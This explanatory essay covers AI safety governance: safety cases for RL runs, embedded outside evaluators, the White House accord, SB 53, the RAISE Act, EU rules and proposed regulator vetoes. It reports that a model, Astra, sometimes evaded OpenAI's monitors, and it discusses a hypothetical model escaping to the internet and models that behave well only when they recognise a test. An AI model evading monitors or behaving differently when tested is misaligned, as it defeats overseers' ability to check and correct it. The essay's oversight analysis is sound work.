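Google DeepMind requires a structured argument, called a safety case, before it releases a model that has reached a threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases have a long history in other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

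As a hypothetical example, a company might claim that a reinforcement learning run won't cause harm outside the company's own computers. It could support this by arguing that the model can't reach the internet and that a monitor would catch it in time if it did. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as failed attempts by testers to break out to the internet for the first, and a record of how often the monitor caught planted misbehavior for the second.

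Reviewers also have to check how the claims fit together. If isolation fails in 1 percent of runs and the monitor misses 10 percent of escapes, an escape goes unnoticed in 0.1 percent of runs, assuming the two failures are independent. If every model clever enough to escape could also fool the monitor, the figure would be 1 percent. Independence is doubtful for a model like Astra, which sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

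A safety case lets an engineer whose monitor is unfinished point to the exact claim that lacks evidence. An executive who wants to ship then has to find other evidence or accept a gap in the argument.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The document it wants to require for frontier RL runs can therefore be weaker than a full safety case.

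The process around the safety case may matter more to engineers than the document itself. In the process 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the group that wrote the case would write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond to it. The case would then go to senior reviewers, including research heads, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. The research leaders in charge of the run would be held accountable for the case in their performance reviews. If someone found a flaw that undermined the case, such as a new security hole, the company would have to be ready to pause every run that relied on that case.

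If any reviewer can stop a run alone, an engineer with evidence against it has to convince only one of them. With three reviewers, and an independent 50 percent chance of convincing each, the chance that at least one stops the run is 87.5 percent. It would be 12.5 percent if all three had to agree. Individual vetoes also make needless delays more likely. If each reviewer would independently stop one sound run in ten by mistake, the three together would stop about 27 percent of sound runs. Executives who won't accept that many delays may appoint reviewers who rarely object.

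OpenAI was already putting these proposals into practice when it published them, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only RL training. They therefore give a reviewer who can stop a run no veto over internal or external deployment. For the safety reviews before those stages, OpenAI said in November only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions and that a board committee may oversee them, which leaves open how often either will do so.

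The board's committee would also get access to the safety cases. It could use them to check whether the chief executive had ignored a warning, if its members had the time and expertise to read them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have the advantage that Anthropic can't demote them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September to give a team of them continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

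By October 15, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

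At that point, only METR had this level of access. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needed the company's approval to publish. The partnership with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was at an early stage. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised something similar. CNA reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

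That fear has some basis, since evaluators may work for several developers and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. But a model's design can affect how dangerous it is. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share design details, after internal approval, when they matter enough, so the company decides when its evaluators need them. Mowshowitz credited developers for letting evaluators in but concluded that they had not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised.

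Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right that six people will miss things. METR could hire more, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but Anthropic would have to give them access.

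An engineer whose managers won't pass on a warning can take it to outside evaluators such as METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying that staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. If an engineer says that a classifier isn't ready, METR can review the test results and publish its own opinion. It can't stop the launch, so its influence depends on whether executives care about the report and whether METR finishes it in time.

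### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers training and deployment. The companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promise an independent outside assessment and oversight by a board committee.

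None of these promises requires a company to hold a model back until it has fixed a problem. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee has to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", but the accord gives no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can look for a lenient auditor.

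The accord could still help engineers, because the committee is supposed to receive reports from the teams that run the controls. If the board gets those reports unedited, directors will see any objection that a manager might have left out, whereas the most senior officials at the Challenger launch never got such a report.

Common standards would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

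### What the state and European laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework has to explain how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. But the law doesn't forbid a company to release a model without adequate safeguards. The company chooses the standard, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

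New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU comes closer to forbidding an unready release. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to go on developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, but the European Commission can investigate companies, fine them and require them to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU.

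The size of the fine matters. In the earlier invented example with a rival about to launch, waiting cost $10 million more than the loss it avoided. A $1 million fine wouldn't make up that difference, even if it were certain. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. A 1 percent chance of that fine adds $15 million to the expected cost of shipping now, which makes waiting cheaper.

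A law that makes companies follow their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less in them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that the company will write "one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real'" if it has to.

OpenAI also has two documents, and its explanation for having both is less sinister. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Companies would probably promise less if breaking any voluntary promise carried a fine. But an engineer can rely on the law only for what is in the legal document. OpenAI's legal document covers models that the company has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get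 around human oversight, so it would give little help to an engineer who wants to delay a training run.

### Protection for staff who report a breach

SB 53 helps engineers more directly through its whistleblower rules. If employees who assess or manage the most serious risks have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the law, it can't punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority. The same protection applies if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

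Suppose a company's published framework promises that a classifier will pass a certain test before release, and an executive orders the launch after the classifier fails. An engineer who objects can say that the launch would be illegal, and the law protects her if she reports it. If the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", she has a much weaker case. Engineers who help write the framework can therefore gain influence over later launches by making its release criteria specific.

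The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. That mainly helps staff in Europe, but the companies discussed here do much of their work in the United States.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

In June 2026, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, and compared AI models to airplanes (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). In November he extended the idea to work inside the company. In the system Mathur describes, companies would assess their alignment, monitoring and security before starting training or internal deployment. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would run tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

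Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Another rule would bar companies from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. That rule would put into law the kind of requirement that companies can now rewrite themselves.

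A company that obeyed all these rules could still be sued for harm. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants existing liability to remain and states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government.

Today an executive can save time by releasing a model before a safeguard is ready. If a law required a licensed tester to approve the safeguard first, the quickest way to release would usually be to finish it, so engineers would be in a better position to ask for staff and computing power. But the engineers' own judgment might count for less, because if the tester passed a classifier they still distrusted, an executive could use the approval to dismiss their objection.

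### Could the regulator get it wrong?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. As Freedom Bunker reports, he objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also argued that if only large companies could afford to follow the rules, those companies would get to write them and shut out newcomers.

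Even an honest regulator will make mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are unready, and the regulator blocks 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 ready ones. More than half of its 17 blocks are mistakes. Using the earlier figures, each correct block avoids $200 million of expected damage to society, or $1.6 billion in total. If delaying a model costs $4 million a day, the 17 blocks cost $68 million a day. The regulator does more good than harm only if it settles cases within about 23 days on average. This calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting, and it assumes that companies would otherwise have released all the unready models.

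So the regulator needs enough skilled staff to work quickly, and much of that expertise is now inside the companies it would regulate. Licensed testers could supply some of it, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. CNA reports that experts have this worry about today's evaluators, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

Mowshowitz supports requiring tests and audits, but he notes that major developers already test their models and that a requirement to test doesn't make the results binding. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Amodei's blocking power partly addresses this problem because a regulator could reject a poor report, but the regulator would still have to recognize that the report was poor.

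### Passing a test without being safe

Clear numbers make a requirement harder to evade, but a company can also work toward the number instead of reducing the risk. For example, engineers could train a model to refuse every attack in a known test but leave it vulnerable to new ones. Testers can guard against this by keeping some attacks secret and looking for new ones before each release. A model may also behave well only because it recognizes a test. OpenAI's training proposals limit how often this may happen before the company has to stop.

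Capability thresholds have similar weaknesses. On the day Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI argued that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

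### What Congress might pass

Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Any strong law would probably have to survive a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If all of them voted for a bill, they would need 4 more senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to override a veto.

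Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance of passing, and that protection for AI whistleblowers might get a large enough majority to override a veto. He also suggests that Congress could make companies secure their model weights against theft by China before they train more powerful models. This could be more useful to security engineers than a broad law about acceptable risk, because an executive would need the engineers' work finished before starting a training run and couldn't avoid the requirement by rewriting the company's policy.
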